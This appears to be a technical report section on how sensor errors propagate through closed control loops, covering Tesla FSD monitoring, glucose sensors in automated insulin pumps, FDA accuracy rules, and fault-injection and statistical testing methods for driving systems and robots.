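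Driver monitoring is supposed to counteract complacency, but Tesla's cabin camera monitoring does not work in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, according to Tesla's manual as cited by Digital Trends. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence that either the software or its monitoring failed.

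According to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla has made driver monitoring work more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but less strict in "higher speed driver profiles", the settings for faster driving. Faster driving shortens *t*(harm), so the less strict monitoring lets drivers pay less attention when they have the least time to react. Tesla may have evidence that this change is harmless, but the release notes don't include any.

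### Alerts and displays

An alert can help a driver notice a problem sooner. Bo Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual alert. A sound reaches a driver who is looking at a phone and would miss a symbol on the car's screen.

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and whether it studied how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to act. Removing the chime would probably slow drivers' responses, based on evidence from takeover experiments. Tesla may have had a reason to remove it, since drivers would soon learn to ignore a chime that sounded at every patch of glare. NHTSA has also asked about Tesla's efforts to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether they made the system miss more real cases.

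A display can show continuously how well the system is performing, rather than giving a sudden alert. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*. An automated car drove 59 Swedish drivers through snow in a simulator. One group had a continuous display of the system's certainty that it could keep driving, and the other did not. The drivers with the display took over faster when they had to and trusted the car less. They also spent more time looking away from the road.

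That combination is good only if the display is accurate. A driver who relies on it is again leaving part of the monitoring to the car, which will show high certainty if it assigns high confidence to a wrong reading. In the Tesla crashes, the software often failed to detect that its view had deteriorated, so it had no uncertainty to display.

A display of what the car perceives has a similar weakness. FSD's older display drew the vehicles and lanes the software had detected, so an attentive driver could see that a car on the road was missing from the screen. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, the new version instead shows a realistic video generated by the same network that drives the car. The video might leave out an object the network has missed, or show a plausible road where the cameras see only fog. Nobody outside Tesla has published a test of whether drivers notice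 errors more or less easily with the new display.

Several alerts at once can make a fault harder to understand. In 2019 the US safety board examined why the pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had not responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor that would have caused the movement. On the accident flights, the sensor's false angle reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to work out why the stabiliser was moving while dealing with these warnings and flying the aircraft by hand.

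The board recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts a failure can set off affect how pilots recognize and respond to it. It also called for cockpit systems that help pilots identify which failure to deal with first. A test of how people respond to a sensor fault should therefore inject the false reading at the sensor and let all its consequences appear.

### When people do catch the fault

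People can catch errors that redundant sensors share, because they have different senses and know the context. In both BlueCruise crashes, according to the NTSB, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary vehicle moments before the crash. One changed lanes safely, while the other lost control and hit the barriers further on. The obstacles were evidently visible to people, though even these drivers had little time.

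A supervisor can also succeed after the automation has failed. Digital Trends reports that a driver using FSD approached a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing. By his account, FSD did not slow down and he swerved at the last moment. Sometimes a supervisor doesn't need to diagnose the fault, if there is a switch that stops the harmful action whatever its cause. The Lion Air crew that flew the day before the crash used such a switch.

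Tesla's own statistics, which nobody has independently audited, appear to favour the combination of machine and supervisor. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, the company counted one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged over 12 months, compared with one per 2.0 million miles for Teslas that people drove themselves with the active safety features on. But drivers choose when to use FSD, so the roads and the weather may differ. A crash also counts against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds before the impact, so the total leaves out a crash that happens six seconds after a driver takes over from a bad situation.

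The figures also cannot separate the driver's contribution from the machine's. That would require knowing how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

Oversight is most promising when a fault develops slowly and the person has an independent way to check it. People with an insulin pump can test a doubtful glucose reading with a finger-prick, because they usually have minutes to do so. Someone beside a robot arm moving at 10 centimetres per second has less time. If they react as quickly as the average driver, the arm travels another 27 centimetres, which may be too far if a hand is in the way.

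Designers can also give the supervisor more time by slowing the machine down. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car at 20 metres per second travels 54 metres during an average takeover and another 25 while it brakes hard, so it stops with 21 metres to spare. At 30 metres per second, the same driver would crash. The car can slow down by itself only if it recognises the fog. If it doesn't, an attentive driver can still slow it down before an obstacle appears.

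## What does automated insulin delivery show about sensor errors in a working loop?

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. An automated insulin delivery system does much of this for them. A sensor under the skin produces a current that rises with the local glucose concentration, and software converts the current into an estimate of blood glucose. A control algorithm then calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin.

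Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, classify automated insulin delivery systems by how much the algorithm is allowed to do. The simplest only reduce or stop insulin when glucose is low. Others also increase insulin when glucose is high, but don't adjust it in between. The most automated continuously adjust insulin to bring glucose towards a target, although hybrid versions still need the user to enter meals.

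SmartAdjust, the software in Insulet's Omnipod 5 pump, is a hybrid system of this last kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes it in a *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The software recalculates the dose every five minutes and aims for a glucose level that the user sets between 110 and 150 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre).

Most of these algorithms are conventional, and none of the studies below used a neural network as the controller. A common type, *model predictive control*, uses equations for the effects of insulin and meals to predict glucose levels, then chooses a dose that should bring them to the target. Some commercial pumps also adapt to the user. The Omnipod 5, for example, re-estimates its user's daily insulin needs from past doses each time the user fits a new pump.

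### A sensor that reads 40 mg/dL too high

Suppose someone's glucose is steady at a target of 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL. The sensor then starts to read 40 mg/dL too high. It shows 150, so the controller gives 40/50 = 0.8 units more than the person needs. Glucose falls to about 70, where the sensor shows 110 and the controller stops correcting. As in the heated room, the loop settles off target by the size of the sensor's offset. Doctors class anything below 70 as low glucose, so a missed snack or a brisk walk could now be enough to push the person into that range.

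Insulin from a pump takes time to reach the blood and then acts for several hours. Suppose the reading stays at 150 mg/dL for the first 15 minutes. A controller that used only the current reading would give 0.8 units at the start and again after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. The total of 3.2 units would be enough to lower glucose by 160 mg/dL, which is more than the 150 mg/dL in the person's blood.

Controllers therefore track insulin that has not yet acted and subtract it from the next dose. They calculate this amount from the pump's own record of doses, which a wrong glucose reading cannot corrupt. With this subtraction, the controller gives the extra 0.8 units only once. Glucose still settles at 70, because the subtraction prevents doses from piling up but does not remove the offset.

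### Why reading high is more dangerous than reading low

A pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so it can only compensate by withholding insulin the person would otherwise need. If someone needs 1 unit an hour, the pump has to stop for 48 minutes to make up for 0.8 extra units, and for more than three hours to make up for 3.2. Glucose also responds to the missing insulin as slowly as it responds to a dose. Eating sugar works faster, but the person has to be awake to do it.

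Some experimental systems have a second pump for glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The controller can then raise glucose as well as lower it, but it relies on the same sensor to determine when to give glucagon. Blauw and colleagues cite a study in which glucagon was less effective at preventing low glucose because sensors that read too high had delayed its delivery.

Low glucose also does its worst damage sooner. It can lead to unconsciousness, seizures, brain damage and death. High glucose usually takes years to damage blood vessels, eyes and kidneys, so people have more time to notice a sensor that reads too low than one that reads too high. But if a sensor reads far too low and the pump withholds insulin for many hours, the person can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can be fatal.

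### What happened in a trial with less accurate sensors

Researchers can hardly give people badly miscalibrated sensors on purpose, but glucose sensors are least accurate on the first day after insertion, so they can test a loop with new sensors instead. In *Sensor Life and Overnight Closed Loop*, Tauschmann, Allen and colleagues (2016) had 12 adolescents spend two nights in a research clinic. In random order, the loop used a sensor inserted that morning on one night and a sensor that was three to four days old on the other. The researchers also measured glucose in blood samples, but the controller did not receive these measurements.

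The new sensors were off by 19.8% on average and the older ones by 13.7%. Glucose control was nearly the same, with blood glucose between 70 and 144 mg/dL for 58% of the night with the new sensors and 56% with the older ones. Tauschmann and colleagues think insulin's slow action helps, because short-lived dosing errors cancel out before they have much effect. They add that this does not protect against prolonged sensor errors.

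This is the only experiment here that compares sensors of different accuracy in a working loop, but it is small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two nights runs from 21 percentage points in favour of the older sensors to 24 in favour of the new ones, so the trial could have missed a considerable effect.

The trial also provides little evidence about miscalibration, because the average error hardly differed between the nights. The new sensors read about 16 mg/dL too low on average and the older ones about 13. The scatter around that average differed more, with a standard deviation of 34 mg/dL for the new sensors and 25 for the older ones. The trial therefore suggests that the loop tolerated extra noise, but doesn't show what a larger offset would have done.

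The offset made the loop look better than it was. According to the sensors, glucose was in the target range for 73% of one night and 71% of the other, about 15 percentage points more than the blood samples showed. Anyone who judges an insulin controller by the same sensor readings it acts on, as many users have to, will overestimate its performance in the same way.

### Separating bias from random error

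A simulation can vary the two kinds of error while keeping everything else the same. Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton (2017), in *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy*, modelled 43 commercial finger-prick meters and a hypothetical perfect one. They simulated the same 100 adults using each meter for 30 days and repeated this 30 times, for a total of more than 10,000 simulated years. Meals and habits were identical for every meter, so any difference in the results came from the meter.

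The virtual adults used insulin pumps but chose their own doses, so this was not an automated loop. The table shows the perfect meter and three of the others. HbA1c is a blood measure that reflects average glucose over the past few months, and a severe low is one that requires another person's help.

| Meter | Average bias | Readings off by more than 5% | HbA1c | Severe lows per person in six months | Insulin per day |
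|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | none | 8.8% | 1.4 | 41.8 units |
| Unbiased but noisy | 0 | 60% | 8.7% | 1.6 | 42.0 units |
| Reads high | +23.6 mg/dL | 70% | 8.4% | 2.3 | 46.8 units |
| Reads low | −21.9 mg/dL | 80% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 42.0 units |

Across all the meters, only bias shifted average glucose, but both bias and random error affected the number of severe lows. Random error probably increased that number because a reading that is too high by chance leads to an extra dose of insulin that nobody can withdraw, while a reading that is too low only leaves glucose high for a while.

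By the usual conversion, a change of 0.4 percentage points in HbA1c corresponds to about 11 mg/dL of average glucose. Roughly half of the bias in the table's two biased meters therefore showed up in the virtual adults' average glucose. This resembles a loop with low feedback gain, as expected when the adults took only eight or nine readings a day and did not correct every high one. An automated pump acts on a new reading every few minutes, so more of the bias would probably reach the user's average glucose.

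The meter that read high also raised insulin use by 12%. An adaptive pump could build such an increase into its estimate of the user's normal need and keep dosing from that estimate for some time after an accurate sensor replaced the faulty one.

Average bias did not fully determine the number of severe lows. One meter with a bias of 12 mg/dL led to 1.6 severe lows, while another with a bias of only 0.7 mg/dL and slightly more random error led to 1.9. The researchers modelled errors at low and high glucose separately, and two meters with the same average bias can differ greatly in the glucose levels at which their errors occur.

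The number of severe lows is also less certain than it appears in the table, because Campos-Náñez and colleagues estimated it from the glucose levels instead of simulating the events directly. One of the three researchers worked for Roche Diabetes Care, which sells meters. The direction of the effects is easy to believe because it follows from how insulin works, but the exact numbers depend on the virtual patients.

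### How accurate are the sensors at low glucose?

Thabit, Leelarathna and colleagues (2015), in *Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Monitoring During Three Closed-Loop Home Studies*, compared more than 10,000 sensor readings with finger-prick tests from 57 people living at home. The average bias was less than 1 mg/dL. But when the finger-prick showed low glucose, the sensor read about 13 mg/dL too high on average, and its typical error was 30.6%, compared with 14.2% overall.

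Part of that bias may come from sorting the data by finger-prick result. Finger-prick tests have random errors too, so some of the lowest results are low by chance, and an accurate sensor would read higher than those. The comparison could also have missed meter errors, because the participants calibrated the sensors with the same meters that supplied the finger-prick results. A meter that always read 10 mg/dL too high would have raised both values without creating a difference between them.

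Thabit and colleagues argue that errors at low glucose matter less in a closed loop, because the algorithm has stopped the insulin by then. That argument holds only if the sensor reading is low enough to trigger the stop. If glucose is 58 mg/dL and the sensor reads 71, a pump that suspends insulin at 70 keeps delivering it.

In *Accuracy and reliability of a continuous glucose monitoring system*, van Baal, Raess and colleagues (2025) tested Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor on 92 hospital patients with low glucose. The sensor's average error was 13.9% in 13 people who injected insulin under the skin for diabetes, and 50.8% in 63 people who received insulin into a vein to lower their glucose quickly for a diagnostic test.

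The error grew with the speed of the fall. It averaged 62.9% when glucose was dropping by more than 1 mg/dL per minute and 35.8% when it was steady or rising slowly. During the diagnostic test, the sensor read higher than the blood samples after 15, 45 and 60 minutes, and the difference had disappeared after 90. (The study also reports an average difference of −15 mg/dL, which fits these results only if the researchers subtracted the sensor reading from the blood value.)

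Delay is a likely cause, because the sensor measures the fluid under the skin, where glucose changes later than in the blood. If glucose falls by 2 mg/dL per minute and the sensor lags by ten minutes, the reading is 20 mg/dL too high. A fast fall often means that too much insulin is already active, so the sensor reads too high when another dose would do the most harm.

Pumps deliver insulin under the skin, not into a vein, so the 13.9% is more relevant to them than the 50.8%. But the 13.9% is based on only 65 readings, six of them below 54 mg/dL, where low glucose becomes more dangerous. None of these patients was in a test of automated dosing.

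### Two recalls of the same sensor

In November 2025, Abbott announced that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors read too low. Abbott (2025) traced the problem to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors in the United States came from that line, and roughly half of those had already been used or had expired.

Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. Abbott's first announcement listed 736 severe events, 57 of them in the United States, and the same seven deaths, all in other countries. FDA put the recall in its most serious class in February 2026.

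According to FDA, people who see a persistent, falsely low reading may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin. An automated pump would skip or delay the insulin by itself. FDA does not say how many of the injured people used such a pump, so the 860 injuries are evidence of the harm a long-lasting sensor error can do when someone acts on it, but they are not a count of closed-loop failures.

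Some of the affected sensors may well have been part of an automated loop, because the recall notice includes instructions for people whose sensor works with a connected insulin device. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the original Libre 3 under a product code that FDA reserves for sensors "not intended to be used with automated insulin dosing (AID) systems".

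An earlier recall involved the opposite error. In July 2024, Abbott warned that a small number of Libre 3 sensors from three production lots read too high. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* reports two injuries and no deaths. According to AI Analytics' copy of the enforcement record, *FDA recall Z-2692-2024*, such readings may lead users to calculate a larger dose than they need or fail to notice that their glucose is falling.

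The 2024 recall involved far fewer reported injuries than the 2025 recall, even though its sensors read too high, which is the more dangerous error. The 2025 recall covered far more sensors, so the lower injury count doesn't show that high readings are safer. Neither notice gives the number of faulty sensors or the size of their errors, so nobody can calculate the risk per faulty sensor from them.

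### Which protections still work when the sensor is wrong?

Many of a pump's protections rely on the glucose reading, so they are wrong by the same amount. If the sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high, an alarm set for 70 goes off only when glucose falls to 30, and a pump set to suspend insulin at 70 also waits until then. In the earlier example, glucose settles at 70 while the display shows 110. If exercise then lowers glucose to 50, the display shows 90 and no alarm goes off.

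Missing readings are easier to deal with than wrong ones. When SmartAdjust has received no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than a preset background rate of insulin until readings return. This fallback needs no glucose reading, but a sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong values never triggers it.

*Dose limits* apply whatever the sensor reads. Suppose the pump may deliver at most 3 units an hour to someone who needs 1. The 0.8 extra units from the example then take 24 minutes to deliver, so the limit delays the harm without reducing it. The limit helps more when a sensor freezes at 300 mg/dL and the controller would otherwise give several extra units at once. Even then, the pump could deliver 4 units too many in two hours, enough to lower glucose by 200 mg/dL. SmartAdjust also has an alert for maximum delivery, which can warn the user of a problem before that much extra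 insulin accumulates.

*A higher target* leaves more room for error. If the sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high, a system with a target of 150 brings glucose down to 110, while one with a target of 110 brings it down to 70. But the higher target also keeps glucose higher when the sensor is right. In a small preliminary study of SmartAdjust, adolescents and adults had sensor readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 72.5% of the time at a target of 110, and for 63.7% at a target of 150.

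*Finger-prick checks* provide an independent reading, but only when someone does them. Blauw and colleagues point out that people may check only every 12 or even 48 hours, so a sensor error can affect dosing for many hours before it is caught. In the three home studies, participants had to recalibrate at bedtime if the sensor read more than 54 mg/dL too high. An offset of 40 mg/dL would not have met that threshold, although routine calibration might have corrected it. For the two Libre 3 recalls, FDA advised people to check with a meter if the reading didn't match their symptoms, which offers little protection during sleep.

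Checking the sensor with a finger-prick test can also introduce an error, because the test may be wrong. Blauw and colleagues therefore recommend not recalibrating the sensor if the two readings agree within their normal margins, and repeating the test once or twice if they don't. They also advise calibrating only when glucose is stable, because when it is changing, the sensor's delay would look like an offset.

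A second sensor can reveal a fault when the two readings diverge, and a finger-prick can then show which one is right. According to Blauw and colleagues, developers disagree about whether the extra safety justifies wearing two. Some errors would affect both sensors. Hydroxyurea, a medicine for sickle cell disease and some cancers, makes certain sensors read too high, and two sensors with the same chemistry would presumably both read too high. FDA warns people who take hydroxyurea not to use SmartAdjust because the pump could give them far too much insulin.

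Stopping the pump can also injure people. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that sometimes falsely detect a blocked insulin line. The pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. Tandem Diabetes had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. The case shows that suspending insulin is a safe fallback only for a limited time, although the error was not in a glucose sensor.

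Despite these weaknesses, automated pumps work well for most users. In the main trial of SmartAdjust, 240 people used the system at home for 13 weeks. Average glucose fell, and FDA attributes none of the three severe lows to automated dosing or a malfunction. But the trial had no control group and covered only about 60 person-years. Even if the sensor caused no severe lows in that time, the true rate could be as high as one per 20 users per year. Rare sensor faults therefore show up only once many people use a product.

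### What US rules require of the sensors

The United States has special accuracy rules for sensors that feed other devices, including automated pumps. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets them out. The manufacturer has to compare the sensor with laboratory blood measurements in a clinical study. For adults, the share of readings close to the blood value must exceed these limits:

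| Sensor reading | Close to the blood value | Not extremely wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% within 15 mg/dL | 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% within 15% | 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% within 15% | 99% within 40% |
| Whole range | 87% within 20% | no separate limit |

The lower end of the measured share's 95% confidence interval must exceed the limit, so that a sensor is less likely to pass by luck in a small study. The Dexcom G6, the first sensor in this class, passed one of the tests narrowly. According to Innolitics, 88.5% of its readings below 70 mg/dL were within 15 mg/dL of the blood value, with a lower bound of 85.4%.

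Two further rules rule out the most dangerous errors. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, no blood value in the study may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. If a person's blood glucose were 69 but the sensor read 181, the controller in the example, with a target of 110, would give about 1.4 units of insulin, enough to lower glucose by another 71 mg/dL.

The rules also cover trends, because controllers use them to predict glucose. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the opposite direction. Manufacturers must also test whether common foods and medicines interfere with the sensor, and show that any gaps in its data are too short to stop a connected device from working as intended.

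These rules come much closer to bounding the harm than an average error would. For example, they would restrict the sensor that reads 40 mg/dL too high. At a true glucose of 110, its reading of 150 is 36% off, which is within the wider limit. Once the loop has brought glucose down to 70, its reading of 110 is 57% off, and the rules allow no more than 1% of readings in that range to be that far off.

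But the limits apply to all the readings in the study together, so they can be met even if a few sensors stay wrong. The same is true of a conformal bound for a whole fleet of robots. The permitted 1% of extremely wrong readings could amount to about 14 minutes a day for each user, which would have little effect in a loop with slow-acting insulin, or it could all come from one user in 100 whose sensor is extremely wrong all the time. A separate limit on how long an individual sensor may stay wrong would distinguish these cases.

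A study done before approval also cannot detect a fault that enters production later. The rules for the original Libre 3's device class require manufacturers to have controls in the factory and at product release. Abbott says its internal testing identified the low readings, but by then customers had already used many of the sensors from the faulty line.

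## Which tests find the worst outcomes before deployment?

The FDA's accuracy rules limit how wrong a glucose sensor may be, but testing the sensor alone cannot show how a pump will respond to its readings. Scoring a car's perception software on recorded drives has the same limit. The software's errors don't change the images that follow, so the test cannot show what those errors would lead to on the road.

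A network that fails to detect the car ahead in 1% of images will miss it 100 times in 10,000 images. If the images are taken at ten per second, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels at most about 6 metres between detections when the misses occur one at a time, but about 300 metres when all 100 come in a row. The network scores 99% in both cases. A closed loop can also cause such a run of misses, because one wrong command may take the car to a position that the recorded images don't cover.

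In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained networks to steer a simulated car from camera images and compared each network's error on recorded images with how well it drove. Networks with the same error could drive very differently. With better-chosen recordings and error measures, the error predicted driving more accurately. These networks steered the car directly, so the study is only indirect evidence about how well perception scores predict driving.

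The scoring software can also be faulty. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores driving software on recorded scenes. They entered a program that received no information about other road users and always drove straight ahead. It scored 79.6 out of 100, while the recorded human drivers scored 74.0.

The cause was a numerical fault that appeared with certain software versions and placed the calculated paths of both the human drivers and the blind program kilometres off the road. NAVSIM doesn't penalise a program for a mistake that the human driver also made, so the blind program kept its points. When the researchers bypassed the faulty calculation, the humans scored 88.9 and the blind program 13.3. Entering a blind program is an easy way to check any driving benchmark.

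### Which commands become unsafe when a reading is wrong?

Before testing a whole loop, engineers need to know which outcomes to look for. *STPA* (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, starts from the harm and works back to its causes:

1. List the harms to prevent and the states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the loop with all its controllers, commands and readings.
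3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Look for the causes, including wrong readings.

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the brakes of Or's warehouse robot, which moves at 1.2 metres per second and brakes when its range sensor reads 0.95 metres.

| Brake command | Sensor error that could cause it | Result |
|---|---|---|
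| Missing | The reading freezes at 3 metres | The robot never brakes |
| Given without need | The sensor reads much too short | The robot stops suddenly, and a vehicle behind may hit it |
| Too late | The sensor reads 0.5 metres too far | The robot hits the obstacle at about 1 metre per second |
| Ended too soon | The reading briefly jumps to 3 metres | The robot releases its brakes in front of the obstacle |

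Engineers could turn each row into a test. For the late command, they could repeat the same approach, increasing the sensor's offset each time. With an accurate sensor, the robot stops 0.2 metres from the obstacle, so collisions should begin at an offset of about 0.2 metres. A collision at an offset of only 0.1 metres would point to another problem, such as worn brakes.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a failure is, and analysts can overlook causes. But they don't need a complete list of faults to identify a dangerous command. Nobody had listed repeated spikes as a possible failure before the accident on Qantas flight 72. An analyst could still have noted that pushing the nose down is unsafe when the aircraft is not close to a stall, and then asked which wrong readings might trigger that command.

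### Fault injection step by step

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately corrupt sensor data and observe how the whole system behaves. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which combines camera and lidar data. The paper's tool, FADE, includes models of 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Some faults come from damage, such as a cracked lens or a lidar that has turned on its mount, and others from the surroundings, such as rain or glare. Each model has adjustable parameters, such as the angles by which the lidar has turned.

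For each fault, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Generate 100 traffic scenarios on motorways, city streets and junctions.
2. Run each scenario without the fault, and continue only if Apollo commits no safety violation.
3. Repeat the scenario with several random versions of the fault.
4. Score each version by how much closer it brought the car to a collision, and by how far it moved the car from its fault-free path.
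5. Keep the four versions with the highest scores, mix and slightly change their parameters, and run the scenario again.
6. Stop when the best four have stayed the same for three rounds.

The fault-free run shows whether Apollo would have had problems even without the fault. Steps 4 to 6 are a *genetic algorithm*, a search that imitates breeding and mutation. The search led to more violations than randomly chosen parameters did in the same number of runs.

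The table shows the average number of violations for each fault in 100 scenarios, over ten repetitions of the experiment.

| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lens | 34.2 | Turned on its mount | 95.0 |
| Colour noise | 33.3 | Shifted on its mount | 90.6 |
| Too much light | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Partly covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or mud on the surface | 85.8 |
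| Blurred image | 25.0 | Signals from other lidars | 78.6 |
| Mud spots on the lens | 24.9 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |
| Wrong white balance | 9.4 | | |

The other seven camera faults caused fewer than three violations each, including 0.6 each for a turned camera and a shifted camera. The same two faults in the lidar were the most harmful, because Apollo gets its distances mainly from the lidar and uses the camera more to recognise objects. In LIBERO-RIG, however, a moved camera was among the worst faults for robot arms, which had no lidar to use instead. The danger of a misaligned sensor therefore depends on what the rest of the system uses it for.

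Some faults were harmful only in specific situations. Apollo mistook green traffic lights for red and stopped at the junction when the image had a reddish tint. When the tint was yellowish, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove on.

The violation counts don't measure how bad the outcomes were, because a violation could be a collision, getting in another road user's way, speeding, running a red light, or failing to reach the destination. The 95 violations with a turned lidar may therefore include many crashes or none. Tian and colleagues left severity for later work. They also acknowledge that the results may depend on how large an error each fault model allowed.

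The group then recreated some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. They selected ten violations from the simulations for each of these five conditions and repeated the selection five times.

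| Fault on the real vehicle | Violations reproduced |
|---|---|
| Partly covered lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Shifted lidar | 80% |
| Turned lidar | 82% |
| Strong light on camera and lidar | 92% |

This is good evidence that the simulated violations were not just products of the simulator. But the researchers selected only faults that had caused many violations in simulation, and only runs in which Apollo had failed. They did not check whether Apollo also copes on the road with the faults it handled in simulation, such as a turned camera. The road tests therefore could not reveal dangers that the simulation had missed, which matter more for a safety decision than false alarms.

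### Injecting errors elsewhere in the loop

Testers can also corrupt the perception software's reports directly, without changing the sensors. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, using a simulated car that had to cross a one-way street through gaps in a line of five cars. They hid cars from the controller, added cars that didn't exist, blanked out part of the view, delayed the reports, rotated the reported positions, or multiplied the distances by a wrong factor. This approach works for any combination of sensors, but the testers have to guess which errors a real fault would produce.

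About 1% of the 8,695 runs without an injected error ended in a collision, so a single clean run doesn't prove that the fault caused a later crash. FADE reduces the risk of a false attribution by treating a fault as the cause only if more than five versions of that fault lead to a violation in the same scenario.

The odds of a collision were about three times as high in the 9,661 runs with error injection as in runs without it. Hidden cars and blind regions raised the odds about fivefold, rotated positions 2.5-fold and non-existent cars 2.2-fold. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but a delay of 0.29 seconds and the wrong distance factor had no clear effect.

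The direction of an error could matter more than its size. Rotating the reported positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision to seven times the normal level. The same rotation to the left had no clear effect, probably because all the traffic came from the left. A team that tested only leftward rotations might have considered the fault harmless.

These figures probably understate the danger of an error that is present, because many of the runs with error injection switched on contained no error. Each error had only a 1% to 50% chance of occurring, either once per run or at every step. At a 50% chance, the odds were 8.5 times as high as normal, and at 1% or 5% they did not clearly change.

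Nascimento and colleagues also report that the car passed other vehicles at an average distance of 7.0 metres, compared with 8.6 metres without error injection. This result is less convincing, because the distance fell by 1.6 metres even when an error had only a 1% chance of occurring. In half of those runs, the software decided at random only once whether to inject an error, so about 99% of that half had no error. Some other difference between the runs with and without error injection probably explains much of the gap.

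Testers can also make the simulation more realistic with a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, in which the driving software runs on the kind of small computer that a vehicle would carry, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and carries out the commands. A simulation run on a powerful workstation may miss delays that would occur in a car.

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used this arrangement to test what happens when camera images arrive too late to be useful. The car completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres when the software lost 1% of the images, 74% when it lost 5%, and 55% when it lost 10%. Car-following still succeeded 94% of the time at 10% loss, so a test that covered only car-following would have missed most of the problem.

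Preparing such tests takes a lot of work, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write them. They estimate that this makes preparation 72 times faster. The generated tests showed the same trends as the engineers' tests, but were least accurate for the most dangerous combination, overtaking with 10% of the images lost. They gave a success rate of 62% instead of 55%, which made the car look safer than it was.

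The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues covers more kinds of fault than FADE and, unlike FADE, includes radar. It has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), with four levels of severity. Each routine corrupts a chosen stretch of a recorded drive and labels every affected frame with the type and severity of the fault. The car in the recording can't react to the fault, so the toolkit doesn't show what harm the fault would do. But developers can use the labels to measure how many frames a monitor takes to detect the fault.

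### Why simply running the system is expensive

Fault injection shows what a fault can do, but not how often the system will fail in use. To estimate that directly, engineers can run the system many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e* to the power −*pn* when *p* is small

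This chance is 5% when *pn* is about 3. If *p* were larger than 3/*n*, the engineers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. They can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about

3 / *n*

To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At ten minutes per run, one robot operating continuously would take almost seven months. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs.

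The rule also requires that the runs resemble actual use. Thirty thousand runs by one robot with a firmly mounted camera provide almost no evidence about robots with loose cameras. If one robot in 10,000 has a loose camera, even a test with 30,000 different robots would include only about three with loose cameras. The count of runs may also have to restart after a software change.

*Importance sampling* reduces the cost by making a rare condition common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one robot in 10,000 has a badly twisted camera. The engineers twist the camera in 500 of 1,000 test runs, which makes the fault 5,000 times as common as in use, so they count each failure in those runs as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 100 of the 500 runs fail, the estimated failure rate from twisted cameras is

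100 · (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 50,000

Plain sampling would need 50,000 runs to produce one such failure on average.

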